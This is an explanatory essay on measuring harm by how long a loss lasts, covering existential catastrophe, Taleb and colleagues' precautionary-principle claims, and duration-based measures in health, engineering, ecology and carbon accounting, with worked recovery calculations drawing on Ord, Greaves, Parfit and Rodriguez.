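# Measuring harm by how long value is lost, and what the permanent loss of the future is worth

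## What does it mean to measure harm by how long it lasts?

Duration-weighted harm measures damage by both how much of a system an event destroys and how long that part stays lost. Transport engineers use a version of it for interrupted metro lines, and philosophers use one for the future of humanity.

Counting how long a loss lasts can change which of two harms is worse. Suppose one accident removes 40% of a system's value for 2 years, and another removes 10% for 20 years. By amount alone, the first loss is four times as bad. To include time, we can measure losses in system-years, where one system-year is the value an undamaged system produces in a year. The first loss is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 system-years and the second is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, so the second is two and a half times as bad. For a fishery that lands 1,000 tonnes a year, the losses are 800 and 2,000 tonnes of fish.

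### Adding up a shortfall

The basic quantity is value flow, the value a system produces per unit of time. Tonnes of fish per year can stand in for the fishery's value flow, and a society's might be well-being per year. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the whole of human history as a curve of value per year over time. The area under the curve is all the value humanity ever achieves. An event that changes the course of history replaces the curve with a different one, and the value of the change is the area between the two.

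Harm is that area when the new curve runs lower. Write u(t) for the value flow the system would have had at time t without the damage, and d(t) for the flow it has with the damage. The duration-weighted harm H is

H = ∫ [u(t) − d(t)] dt

where the integral runs from the moment of damage to the moment when the undamaged system would have come to its end. In words: at every moment take the gap between what the system would have produced and what it does produce, and add up the gaps. If the gap is constant, the integral becomes a multiplication. An event that destroys a fraction f of a system with a steady value flow v, for a duration D, does harm

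H = f × v × D

With v set at one system-year per year, this gives the 0.8 and the 2.0 above.

Real damage rarely ends on a fixed date. It heals quickly at first and then more slowly. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026), which deals with large interlinked systems of machines and computers, gives r₀/λ as the total over all time for a disturbance that starts at size r₀ and fades exponentially at a rate λ. The two accidents rank in the same order under this rule. A 40% loss that fades at a rate of 0.5 per year (it halves about every 17 months) adds up to 0.8 system-years, and a 10% loss that fades at 0.05 per year (it halves about every 14 years) adds up to 2.0. A small loss that fades slowly can add up to more than a large one that fades quickly, which is why engineers who study metro disruptions, as in *Causal resilience curves* (2023), report the area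 separately from the depth and the recovery time.

The formula measures harm by comparing what happens after an event with what would have happened without it. If a fire completely destroys a building a week before its scheduled demolition, the harm is the loss of one week's use. A harmful event can also make things better for a while, which reduces the total harm. For example, if fish stocks grow during years of low catches and catches later rise above their old level, Ord subtracts the value of the extra catch from the value lost in the low years.

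Ord states two conditions that a theory of value must meet for this framework to apply. Value must be at least roughly a quantity, so that adding it up makes sense, and each piece of it must belong to a particular time. Classical utilitarianism meets both, since the height of the curve at any moment is the happiness minus the suffering that exists then. A theory that ranks histories by the average well-being of everyone who will ever live fails the second condition, because what one century contributes to the average depends on how many people live in all the others. Ord also notes that the framework covers only value, so if morality contains unbreakable rules or personal freedoms that have nothing to do with value, the area between two curves does not measure them.

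### Losses that do not end

A permanent loss is a shortfall in value that is never made up. It may be partial, as when a river delta permanently loses a tenth of its farmland to the sea, or complete. Ord considers only futures of finite length, in which the total harm from a permanent loss is its size multiplied by the time remaining. A permanent loss of 10% amounts to 100 system-years if the system had 1,000 years ahead of it, and 100,000 if it had a million.

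Whether a loss is permanent depends partly on what would have happened anyway. Ord points out that a scientific discovery seems to make all later times better, but usually someone else would have made it a little later, so its benefit is temporary. He suggests that saving something irreplaceable from permanent destruction is one way to avoid this problem. The same reasoning applies to harm. Competitors or a new factory can take over the output of a factory that burns down, but nothing can take the place of an extinct species.

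Ruin is a loss from which a system cannot recover, so that its later possibilities end. The usual example is a gambler who loses his entire fortune and can no longer play. With one coin left he could still win later hands, but with nothing he loses every hand he would have played, including the good ones. Probability theorists call such a point an absorbing barrier, because the process stops there. Ruin is narrower than permanent loss. A delta that permanently loses a tenth of its farmland is not ruined, because it still has farms.

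An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys definitions that differ in detail and explains why extinction alone is too narrow. A nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level who never rebuild a technological civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. People would survive in both cases, but most of humanity's potential would be lost.

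One of Greaves's imaginary cases separates the size of a harm from its permanence. In the twenty-first century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. On Ord's graph this is a very deep, narrow trench, while extinction is a shallower one that lasts until the end of the future. Duration-weighted harm depends on the area, so with enough victims the loss of value could equal that of extinction, even though it ends within two centuries. Greaves calls the case unrealistic and suggests that a definition of existential catastrophe might require permanence precisely to exclude it, since the cases that worry people in practice are the long ones.

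Nobody knows in advance how long a loss will last, so we can measure the harm by its expected value. The expected value of an action or event is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Greaves describes a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of falling. Suppose the regime causes a loss of 800 system-years if it lasts and 40 if it falls early. The expected harm is 0.99 × 800 + 0.01 × 40, or 792.4 system-years. The small chance of escape hardly changes the total, and Greaves thinks the takeover can still be called an existential catastrophe.

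### The 2014 paper and its three claims

The boldest use of this measure is in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, a working paper from New York University's School of Engineering (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014). The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has established how likely the harm is. Taleb and his colleagues try to give it a basis in probability theory. In their version, if an action is suspected of risking severe harm to public health or the environment at large, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and its proponents must supply the proof. Taleb is known for his books on rare and extreme events, and his co-authors are a philosopher, a mathematician and two researchers from the New England Complex Systems Institute.

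Taleb and colleagues wanted a precautionary principle with a narrow scope. Critics had long complained that precaution, applied everywhere, would forbid nearly everything, and Taleb and colleagues agreed that indiscriminate use could block reasonable risks. They therefore divided harms into two classes. Local harm stays where it starts, people can usually recover from it, and past data give some indication of its likelihood. For this class they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which weights gains and losses by their probabilities and compares the totals. Systemic ruin spreads through a connected system and cannot be undone, with the extinction of humanity or of all life as the extreme case. Their advice for this class is to "avoid at all costs". They classed genetically modified crops as a risk of systemic ruin, because the plants can spread and interbreed beyond anyone's control.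 They left nuclear energy, at least in small amounts, to cost-benefit analysis, because its accidents stay local. A year later, four of the five took the same approach to the climate. In *Climate models and precautionary measures*, Norman, Read and colleagues (2015) proposed asking what the right policy would be if nobody had a reliable climate model.

Part of Taleb and colleagues' case against risking ruin is about repetition and doesn't depend on how bad ruin is. Someone who keeps taking a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin because each risk is small will eventually lose everything. The chance of ruin is about 63% after 10,000 independent rounds and above 99% after 50,000. They conclude that policy should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

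The rest of the case does concern how bad ruin is, and it contains three claims:

1. **The duration claim.** Harm is the amount of destruction added up over the time it persists.
2. **The infinity claim.** Harm that lasts forever is infinite, and no finite gain can balance it.
3. **The divergence claim.** As the destroyed share of a system approaches 100%, the harm rises towards infinity.

The duration claim restates the formula for H. Taleb and colleagues identify harm with "the integrated level of destruction over the time it persists", and they add that risk managers could use the same measure to assess local harms better. The measure applies to harms of any size, whether to the fishery or to the human species.

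The claim of infinite harm comes from letting the duration in that formula increase without limit. A system that loses a tenth of its value flow loses 10 system-years in a century and 1,000 in ten thousand years, and if the loss extends to all future times, the total exceeds any finite figure. Taleb and colleagues then argue that an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. They say potential gains are necessarily finite, so no gain can make up for even a tiny chance of such a harm, and cost-benefit analysis stops being useful. They extend the argument to cases where the best estimate of the probability is zero but the estimate is uncertain, because allowing for that uncertainty makes the expected harm infinite again.

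Taleb and colleagues argue that destroying a whole system is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it. If harm were proportional to the destroyed fraction f, it would be exactly ten times as bad. Their divergence claim is that harm grows out of all proportion as f nears 1, because of "the value placed on a future that ceases to exist". A harm function like this, in which harm does not rise in proportion to the amount destroyed, is called non-linear. The claim is easy to confuse with the paper's separate point that a fall from 10 metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from 1 metre, which is about how much damage a shock causes rather than how bad a given amount of damage is.

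The infinity claim and the divergence claim have different grounds, but they are easy to confuse because they appear a few lines apart in the paper and both end in infinity. In the infinity claim, the harm is infinite because it never stops, whether the loss is partial or complete. (The authors say they are interested in complete destruction, of a system or of some irreplaceable aspect of it.) The divergence claim depends on the share destroyed.

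The infinity claim and the divergence claim can give different answers, as two cases show. Suppose a system loses 10% of its value flow forever. The harm is infinite under the infinity claim, but the divergence claim gives no reason to think so, since 10% is far from 100%. Suppose instead that a disaster destroys 99.9% of a system, which stays in that state for 50 years and then recovers completely. Adding up the shortfall over time gives 49.95 system-years, a large but finite harm. The divergence claim, if it considers only the share destroyed, puts the harm far higher because that share is so close to 100%. An objection to one claim therefore may not apply to the other. The infinity claim is most vulnerable when every available option carries some chance of permanent harm. For the divergence claim, the main difficulty is explaining why destroying the last tenth is worse than destroying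 the first.

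## Which measures in use already count duration, and how do they treat loss without end?

Health agencies, engineers, ecologists and carbon accountants already multiply the size of a loss by how long it lasts. Their methods give finite figures even for losses that never end, such as deaths and extinctions. Each field stops counting at the end of a reference lifespan, at recovery, or at a fixed horizon, a date after which nothing counts. A discount rate has a similar but gradual effect, reducing the value of each later year by a fixed percentage. These cutoffs and discounts matter for Taleb and his colleagues' infinity claim, which depends on letting the duration grow without limit.

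### Health: years of life

The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is the usual unit for comparing the damage that diseases and injuries do. One DALY is the loss of one year of life in full health. *The Global Burden of Disease concept*, part of an older World Health Organization (WHO) guide, gives the formula:

DALY = YLL + YLD

Years of life lost (YLL) equals N × L, where N is the number of deaths and L is the standard life expectancy at the age of death. In its simplest form, years lived with disability (YLD) is the number of cases multiplied by how long each case lasts and by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death).

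Suppose an outbreak kills 100 people who each had 40 years of standard life expectancy left, and gives 1,000 others an illness with a disability weight of 0.2 for 5 years. The deaths account for 100 × 40 = 4,000 DALYs and the illnesses for 1,000 × 0.2 × 5 = 1,000. Because both totals are in the same unit, a health ministry can compare a vaccine that prevents deaths with a treatment that shortens illness.

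A death is permanent, but it counts as a finite number of lost years because, as in the formula for H, the count stops when the person would have died anyway. Nobody knows when a victim would otherwise have died, so health agencies use a standard life table. *The Global Burden of Disease concept* sets life expectancy at birth at 80 years for men and 82.5 for women. The WHO's current Global Health Estimates, which cover 2000 to 2021 according to Our World in Data's *Burden of disease*, set it at about 92 years for both sexes. The death of a newborn boy therefore counts as about 12 more DALYs under the new table than under the old.

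The WHO sets the standard higher than most people can expect to live, and applies it everywhere so that a death at 30 counts the same in a poor country as in a rich one. Early studies of the burden of disease also discounted future years at 3% a year, which cut the newborn boy's 80 years to about 30. The WHO has since dropped the discount, which made deaths count for less relative to temporary illness. The boy's death counts as much as a year of the example illness in 150 people with the discount, and in 400 people without it.

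For each death, DALYs count the years the person had left under a standard life expectancy, and they leave out people who would have been born later. If a disease killed all 8 billion people alive, and they had an average of 50 years left by that standard, the loss would be 400 billion years of life. Oddly, the total would be the same if the same number of people died at the same ages over several centuries and humanity survived.

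### Engineering: lost function until recovery

Engineers draw the performance of a power grid or water system as a curve that drops in a disaster and then climbs back. Poulin and Kane (2021), in *Infrastructure Resilience Curves*, trace this curve to a 2003 paper by Bruneau and colleagues, who proposed it for communities hit by earthquakes. If Q(t) is the performance at time t as a percentage of full function, the loss is

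Loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt

where the integral runs from the earthquake to the end of the recovery. The unit is the percent-day. When performance drops suddenly and then recovers at a steady pace, the lost area is a triangle, so engineers call the method the "resilience triangle". The area is half the initial drop multiplied by the recovery time. If a grid loses 60% of its function and recovers over 10 days, the loss is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percent-days, the equivalent of 3 days of total blackout.

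Poulin and Kane reviewed 273 publications on infrastructure and found that measures of this kind were the most common way to summarise a curve. They also found that few engineers examine the assumption that every unit of performance multiplied by time is equally valuable. Eight one-hour power cuts at different hospitals have the same area as one eight-hour cut at a single hospital of the same size. If each hospital's backup power lasts two hours, only the long cut puts patients at risk. A few of the publications account for such cases by letting harm rise faster than the length of the disruption.

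The formula needs a recovery date, and some systems never fully recover. Poulin and Kane found four common ways to choose the end of the count:

- the average recovery time, which cuts off any recovery slower than average
- the longest recovery time, which is undefined if a system never fully recovers
- a period that matters to the people affected, such as how long a region's reserves of fresh water last
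- the planning period for the system, which in the studies ranged from 1 year to 100

Some engineers avoid the problem by changing what counts as recovery. One study of public transport treated the disruption as over once daily ridership reached 95% of its old level. Another study, of how utilities restored service after a disaster, removed "permanently lost customers" from the target, so their loss counted as zero. Removing them makes sense for a utility that wants to know how fast its crews repaired the lines, since the crews could not reconnect people who had moved away. But it leaves out much of the harm to the city. Poulin and Kane report that three years after Hurricane Katrina, some regions had half as many electricity customers as before the storm. If loss is measured against the old level, a region that stays at half its customers loses half a system-year every year.

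Equipment with a planned working life has a more natural end date. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, score a system's ability to recover as

ρ = (1 − q) × (1 − t_res / (t_mission − t_fail))

Here q is the reliability still missing after the repair, t_res is the repair time, t_mission is the planned life of the system and t_fail is the time of the failure. A pump with a planned life of 50 years that breaks down in year 10 has 40 years left. If engineers restore it to new condition in 4 years, the pump scores 1 × (1 − 4/40) = 0.9. If the repair takes 40 years or more, the pump scores 0, the same as if nobody ever repaired it. That is reasonable for a pump, which the operator would have replaced by then, but a city or a coastline has no planned life to use in the calculation.

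Engineers can also keep a permanent loss finite by reporting an average. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) includes both the lost area and the ratio of the area under the actual curve to the area under the undamaged one. For a permanent loss of 1%, the ratio is 0.99 over any period, while the lost area grows as the period lengthens.

The ratio has the opposite problem with temporary losses, because their share of the total shrinks as the period gets longer. A complete shutdown lasting 2 years gives a ratio of 0.98 over a century, which is worse than the permanent 1% loss, but 0.998 over a thousand years, which is better. Over an unlimited period, the ratio for any temporary disaster reaches 1, the same as for no disaster, so averaging avoids the infinite total but also ignores every harm that ends.

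### Ecology: species, area and years

Life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to waste. For the land that a crop or mine uses, ecologists multiply the potentially disappeared fraction of species (PDF) by the area and the time. PDF is the share of species that a model predicts will disappear because of the land use. The usual unit is the PDF-square-metre-year, though hectares are easier to use for a farm.

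The Life Cycle Initiative, hosted by the UN Environment Programme, has tried to bring the competing methods into one standard called GLAM. Work began in 2013, and the Initiative launched version 1.0.2024.10 in October 2024, according to *Life Cycle Initiative launches GLAM 1.0.2024.10* (2024) by FSLCI, an association of life-cycle specialists.

The standard approach to land use separates damage that nature can repair from damage that it cannot. It has three parts, in which A is the area:

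1. **Occupation** is the loss while people use the land: PDF × A × years of use.
2. **Transformation** is the loss while the land recovers afterwards. If recovery is steady, this is another triangle: ½ × PDF × A × recovery time.
3. **Permanent impact** is whatever never recovers: the permanent PDF × A × the modelling period.

Suppose a farmer clears one hectare of forest and farms it for 20 years, during which 40% of the species are missing. After the farmer leaves, species return steadily over 100 years, except for 1% that never do. The loss during occupation is 0.40 × 1 × 20 = 8 PDF-hectare-years. The loss during recovery, for the 39% that return, is ½ × 0.39 × 1 × 100 = 19.5 PDF-hectare-years. The permanent loss is 0.01 PDF-hectare-years for each year of the modelling period after the farmer leaves, so it comes to 1 over 100 years and 5 over 500 years. It takes 2,750 years to equal the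 other two losses combined.

Analysts must choose a modelling period and justify it, because nothing about the forest determines one. Reporting permanent impact separately, rather than within a single combined figure, at least lets readers see how much of the total depends on that choice.

The method also assumes that area and time are interchangeable, so that using ten hectares for one year is as bad as using one hectare for ten years. This is a fair approximation when species can return from neighbouring land, but it works less well for a species that lives nowhere else. Newer models therefore weight a regional loss by how much it adds to the risk of global extinction. The weight makes the loss larger but does not determine how many years of extinction to count.

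Time limits can also change which crops are counted as causing the harm. Many climate calculations for farm products assign the entire effect of clearing a forest to the crops of the first 20 or 30 years, and some assign it to the first year alone. A crop grown in year 31 is then counted as causing no damage from land use, even though in most places the forest would return if farming stopped, so the crop helps keep it from growing back.

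### Climate: tonnes of carbon and years of storage

Tonne-year accounting puts a value on storing carbon for a limited time. Keeping one tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air for one year is one tonne-year. If a landowner grows trees that hold one tonne for 40 years before a fire releases it, the storage amounts to 40 tonne-years. To find out how much of an emission this makes up for, we need to know how many tonne-years an emission causes. If a(t) is the share of an emitted tonne still in the air after t years, the total up to a horizon T is

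E(T) = ∫ a(t) dt, from 0 to T

and the credit for storage is tonnes × years stored ÷ E(T).

This total has no upper limit in a formula that climate scientists commonly use. In the version from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fifth assessment report (2013), oceans and plants absorb more than half of an emitted tonne within a century, but about 22% stays in the air permanently. (Chemical reactions with rock would remove most of this remainder over hundreds of thousands of years, but the formula does not cover such long periods.) The tonne causes about 52 tonne-years in the first 100 years and about 184 in the first 500, and it adds more than a fifth of a tonne-year every year after that.

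The credit for the trees therefore depends on the horizon. Over 100 years, their 40 tonne-years offset about three-quarters (40/52) of a one-tonne emission. Over 500 years, they offset 22%. With no horizon they offset nothing, because the emission's total is infinite and any finite amount of storage divided by it is zero. Even storing a billion tonnes for a thousand years would not offset emitting one tonne. This is the infinity claim at a small scale, and few people who manage carbon would accept the result.

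A fixed horizon can produce strange results too. Storing a tonne for 60 years earns 115% (60/52) of the credit for never emitting it, even though the tonne is later released. Another version of the method avoids this by treating storage as a delay and counting only the tonne-years that the delay pushes past the horizon. A 40-year delay earns about 33% of full credit under a 100-year horizon and 6% under a 500-year horizon. Full credit requires storage for the whole period, but under a 100-year horizon a tonne released in year 101 still counts as never emitted.

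Some economists use a discount rate instead of a time horizon, which shifts the disagreement to the choice of rate. If a tonne does the same damage whenever it enters the air, delaying its emission by 40 years avoids 69% of the damage at a discount rate of 3% and 33% at 1%.

Governments have agreed to use a 100-year horizon when they report emissions under the Paris Agreement. They convert methane and other gases into equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide by comparing the warming each causes over that period. Using the same horizon makes the reports comparable, but the 100-year cutoff doesn't correspond to any particular change in the climate.

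### One permanent loss under seven rules

The table compares, in system-years, a permanent loss of 1% of a system's value flow with the two accidents described at the start, a 40% loss for 2 years and a 10% loss for 20 years. The permanent loss equals 0.01 × the number of years if a horizon is used, and 0.01 ÷ the rate if a discount rate is used.

| Rule | 1% forever | 40% for 2 years | 10% for 20 years |
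|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year horizon | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 100-year horizon | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 500-year horizon | 5.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 3% discount rate, no horizon | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| 1% discount rate, no horizon | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.81 |
| 0.1% discount rate, no horizon | 10.0 | 0.80 | 1.98 |
| No horizon and no discount | infinite | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The two temporary losses keep the same order under every rule, and their sizes change little. Their order would reverse only with a discount rate above about 13% a year or if counting stopped after 8 years. The permanent loss is the smallest of the three under a 20-year horizon, the middle one under a 100-year horizon and the largest under a 500-year horizon. Duration-weighted measures therefore rank temporary harms reliably, as long as the count runs past the recovery, but where they rank a permanent harm depends on the choice of horizon or discount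 rate.

Rougher scales avoid the choice by treating very long harms and permanent ones alike. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) scores the duration of a harm from 1 to 3 and puts both "generational" and "permanent" harms in the top class.

The duration claim has good support in these fields, where specialists adopted versions of it for everyday problems. Their finite figures neither support nor refute the claim that permanent harm is infinite. Several are finite only because someone chose a point at which to stop counting, and a person who thinks permanent harm is infinite can reply that the years after that point are just as real as the years before it.

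That reply is weaker when the limit estimates when the loss would have happened anyway. People die and pumps wear out, so a life table or a planned working life describes something real, even if the exact figure is debatable. A horizon of 100 or 500 years for carbon or land does not estimate when anything will end. Statisticians can estimate the lifespan of a person or a pump from the records of many others, but they have no such records for humanity. A finite value for humanity's future therefore has to rest on something else, such as an estimated yearly risk of extinction or a reason to discount later generations.

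## When is destroying the whole worse than ten times destroying a tenth?

Destroying a whole system is far more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it if the tenth would grow back and the whole would not. If neither would grow back, it is exactly ten times as bad. Taleb and colleagues claim that harm rises towards infinity as the destroyed share nears 100%. Their claim therefore depends mostly on how recovery changes with the size of the damage.

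People also call harm non-linear when a shock twice as large does more than twice the damage, or when a system that loses twice as many of its parts loses more than twice as much output. These are separate matters. Hailstones twice as wide may break twenty times as many panes in a greenhouse, but each pane still costs the same to replace. If someone burns the surviving copies of an ancient book one at a time, each match destroys one copy, but the text survives until the last copy burns.

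### From shock to damage

Taleb and colleagues argue that everything that has survived must respond non-linearly to shocks. They call a thing fragile if one shock of size X harms it more than k shocks of size X/k. Besides the 10-metre fall, they give the example of a large stone, which hurts more than the same weight of pebbles thrown one after another.

Their argument starts from the fact that fragile things still exist. Seismologists record millions of earthquakes a year. If tremors damaged a coffee cup in proportion to their strength, the small ones would add up and soon break it. Cups last for years, so a small tremor must do much less damage, relative to its strength, than a large one.

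Suppose damage rises with the square of the shock. One shock of size 10 then does 100 units of damage, while ten shocks of size 1 do 10 units in total. This is also why Taleb and colleagues define fragility as being "harmed by uncertainty". A shock of size 5 does 25 units of damage, but a shock equally likely to have size 0 or size 10 does 50 units on average, even though its average size is also 5. Taleb and colleagues conclude that if people must pollute, small amounts of many unrelated pollutants are safer than a large amount of one.

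The argument works well for cups but less well for things that heal. Every scrape does some damage to skin, but skin lasts because it heals between scrapes. Survival therefore shows either that small shocks do little damage or that the damage heals, and only the first makes the response to shocks non-linear.

A bigger limitation is that the curve gives only the fraction f destroyed by a shock of a given size, and f cannot go above 1. Falls from 50 metres and 200 metres both kill a person, and the curve doesn't measure how much worse death is than a broken leg. Taleb and colleagues nevertheless justify precaution against complete destruction by "the nonlinear response of natural systems". That response is a good reason to expect large shocks to destroy whole systems more often than a proportional rule would suggest, but it doesn't show that destroying a whole system is disproportionately bad.

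### From damage to lost value

A damaged system need not lose output in proportion to the damage. A country that loses a tenth of its food supply can cope by feeding less grain to animals, while a country down to its last tenth is already starving. Suppose the value flow equals the square root of the share of the system that remains. Losing 10% of the system then reduces the value flow by about 5%, losing 90% by 68%, and losing everything by 100%. For each year the damage lasts, destroying the whole is between 19 and 20 times as bad as destroying a tenth.

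That ratio is above ten, but it stays finite as f approaches 1. If the worst a system can do is produce nothing, the harm in one year can never exceed one system-year. The total harm can then be infinite only if it lasts infinitely many years.

In some systems, however, losing a tenth is as bad as losing the whole for as long as the loss lasts. A bridge missing one of its ten spans, for example, carries no traffic until the gap is closed. Applying the divergence claim also requires deciding what counts as the whole system, because each span is a tenth of the bridge but also a whole span.

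### From damage to recovery

To isolate the effect of recovery, assume again that value flow is proportional to what remains. Suppose also that the system regrows from its own survivors, as a fish stock or a human population does. Biologists often describe such growth with the logistic equation. If x is the share of the system that exists at time t, then

dx/dt = g·x·(1 − x)

where g is the growth rate when there is plenty of room. A small remnant grows by nearly g each year, and growth slows as the system approaches its full size.

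The harm is the shortfall, 1 − x, added up over time. Dividing both sides of the growth equation by g·x shows that the shortfall equals (1/g)·(dx/dt)/x. A system that starts with a share 1 − f and grows back to 1 therefore loses

H = ∫ (1 − x) dt = (1/g) ∫ dx/x = (1/g) · ln(1/(1 − f))

system-years, where the integral over x runs from 1 − f to 1. The logarithm depends on how many times over the survivors must multiply to fill the system again.

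At a growth rate of 2% a year, close to the fastest the world's population has ever grown, destroying 10% of the system causes a loss of 5.3 system-years. The loss is 35 system-years for destroying 50%, 115 for 90%, and 230 for 99%. If only 1,000 of 8 billion people survived and their descendants repopulated the world at that rate, the loss would be about 795 system-years. Slower growth raises all these figures by the same factor, so at 0.1% a year, the loss from a 90% disaster is about 2,300 system-years.

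The harm does rise faster than the damage. Ten separate disasters that each destroy a tenth, with full recovery in between, together lose about 53 system-years, the same as a single disaster that destroys 65%. The curve also diverges as f approaches 1, as Taleb and colleagues' third claim requires, because the logarithm grows without limit.

But it diverges extremely slowly. Each tenfold cut in the number of survivors adds only about 115 system-years, because a tenth as many people need about 115 extra years to grow back to the same number. With two survivors, the fewest who could have children, the formula gives about 1,106 system-years. Two people could hardly repopulate the Earth, but the formula does not account for inbreeding or famine. For the harm to reach a million system-years while recovery remained certain, the surviving share would have to be about 1 in 10 to the power of 8,686,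 which is far less than one person.

With no survivors, the system cannot regrow, and it loses everything it would have produced from then on. If humanity had a million years ahead of it, that loss is 1,000,000 system-years. The harm is therefore about 1,100 system-years with two survivors and 1,000,000 with none, and the whole difference comes from the failure to recover. The difference is infinite only if the future is infinite, which is the infinity claim again.

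Other kinds of recovery give quite different answers. The table compares four, assuming a million-year future and, where there is recovery, a rate of 2% a year. Harms are in system-years.

| How the system recovers | 10% destroyed | 90% destroyed | 100% destroyed | Whole compared with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year closes 2% of the remaining gap | 5 | 45 | 50 | 10 times |
| Outsiders rebuild 2% of the system each year | 0.25 | 20 | 25 | 100 times |
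| Survivors regrow at up to 2% a year | 5.3 | 115 | 1,000,000 | about 190,000 times |
| No recovery at any level of damage | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 times |

A town that burns to the ground can recover completely if the rest of the country sends builders, so the harm is finite even though f is 1. Humanity has no one outside it who could help it rebuild. This absence of outside help, rather than a general law about large fractions, supports Taleb and colleagues' decision to treat local and global harms differently.

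### The chance of never recovering

Recovery from a partial loss is never certain. Let q(f) be the probability that a system which loses a fraction f never recovers, R(f) the harm if it does recover, and L the harm if it does not. The expected harm is

(1 − q(f)) × R(f) + q(f) × L

Suppose a disaster kills 90% of humanity with a million-year future at stake, and there is a 1% chance that the survivors eventually die out without rebuilding. The expected harm is 0.99 × 115 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,100 system-years. Without that 1% chance it would be 115, so nearly all of the expected harm comes from the chance that the loss is permanent. Even a 1 in 8,700 chance would double the harm from 115 system-years.

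If the survivors lived on permanently at a tenth of the old level, L would be 900,000 and the expected harm about 9,100. The result hardly changes, because losing nine tenths of the future's value is nearly as large a loss as losing all of it.

The shape of q therefore matters much more than the shape of the recovery curve. If q rose in proportion to f, from 0.1% at a tenth destroyed to 1% at total destruction, expected harm would again be roughly proportional to the damage. But q must reach 100% when nobody is left, and it gets there somewhat earlier, since one survivor cannot start a population. Some animals need large groups to find mates or fend off predators, so their point of no return may come when many are still alive. Harm rises sharply wherever recovery stops being likely, which may be well before total destruction.

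### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before it. Parfit asked which step is larger, the one from peace to 99% dead or the one from 99% to 100%.

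The step from peace to a war that kills 99% of people involves 99 times as many deaths as the step from that war to one that kills everyone, but Parfit thought the second step was much worse. According to The Psychologist magazine, his reason was that even a tiny number of survivors could carry civilisation on for millions of years, whereas extinction would end it. *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of preventing existential catastrophes, reports that he also expected civilisation to recover from the smaller war, though only after centuries.

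The recovery formula gives a rough size for each step. At 2% growth with certain recovery, the war that kills 99% means losing 230 system-years. Extinction means losing 1,000,000 if the future would have lasted a million years, so the second step, from 99% killed to extinction, is more than 4,000 times the first. The second step would be smaller than the first if the future were shorter than about 460 years. This comparison assumes that future people count as much as present ones, which many philosophers dispute.

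Parfit's ranking also requires q(0.99), the chance that the survivors of the 99% war never recover, to be below about one half. If it were 50%, the expected harm of that war would be about 500,000 system-years, and the two steps would be the same size. Above 50%, the first step would be larger.

### How likely is recovery?

No one can estimate q for humanity from past cases, because no disaster has killed 90% of the world's people. In a study published on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez estimated part of q by asking whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation. She drew on history, popular books and interviews with experts. The table shows her judgements beside the harm that the recovery formula gives at 2% growth if the survivors recover.

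| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of direct extinction | Harm with recovery, in system-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely | 35 |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely | 115 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive ruin, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely | 461 |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None assumed | Passes 50% somewhere in this range | 576 to 691 |

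Part of her reasoning is genetic. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest number of people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at 100 to 1,000. Falling below it makes inherited disease more common but does not guarantee extinction. She points out that the roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. According to a summary of a later interview with her, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), 300 survivors might be enough.

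Her 50% point is 8,000 to 80,000 survivors, well above the genetic minimum, because small groups also have to grow food and survive droughts and epidemics. The evidence on whether modern people could do this is mixed. Humans lived without industry for hundreds of thousands of years, but well-equipped European explorers starved in places where local people lived comfortably. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did.

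Rodriguez gives two main replies. First, after a disaster that left buildings and stores intact, survivors would have what she calls a grace period, perhaps a year to a decade, when they could live on existing supplies while they learned to farm. Second, between 1 and 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, at least 50 million people could still feed themselves.

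Her other argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and humanity dies out only if every group does. If each of n groups dies out with probability p, and their fates are independent, the probability that they all die out is pⁿ. Suppose 8 million people survive and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If they live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45%, and with 8 groups of a million it is 92%. Rodriguez finds the 99% figure hard to believe for the two larger group sizes, since a group of a million would have to lose virtually everyone to die out.

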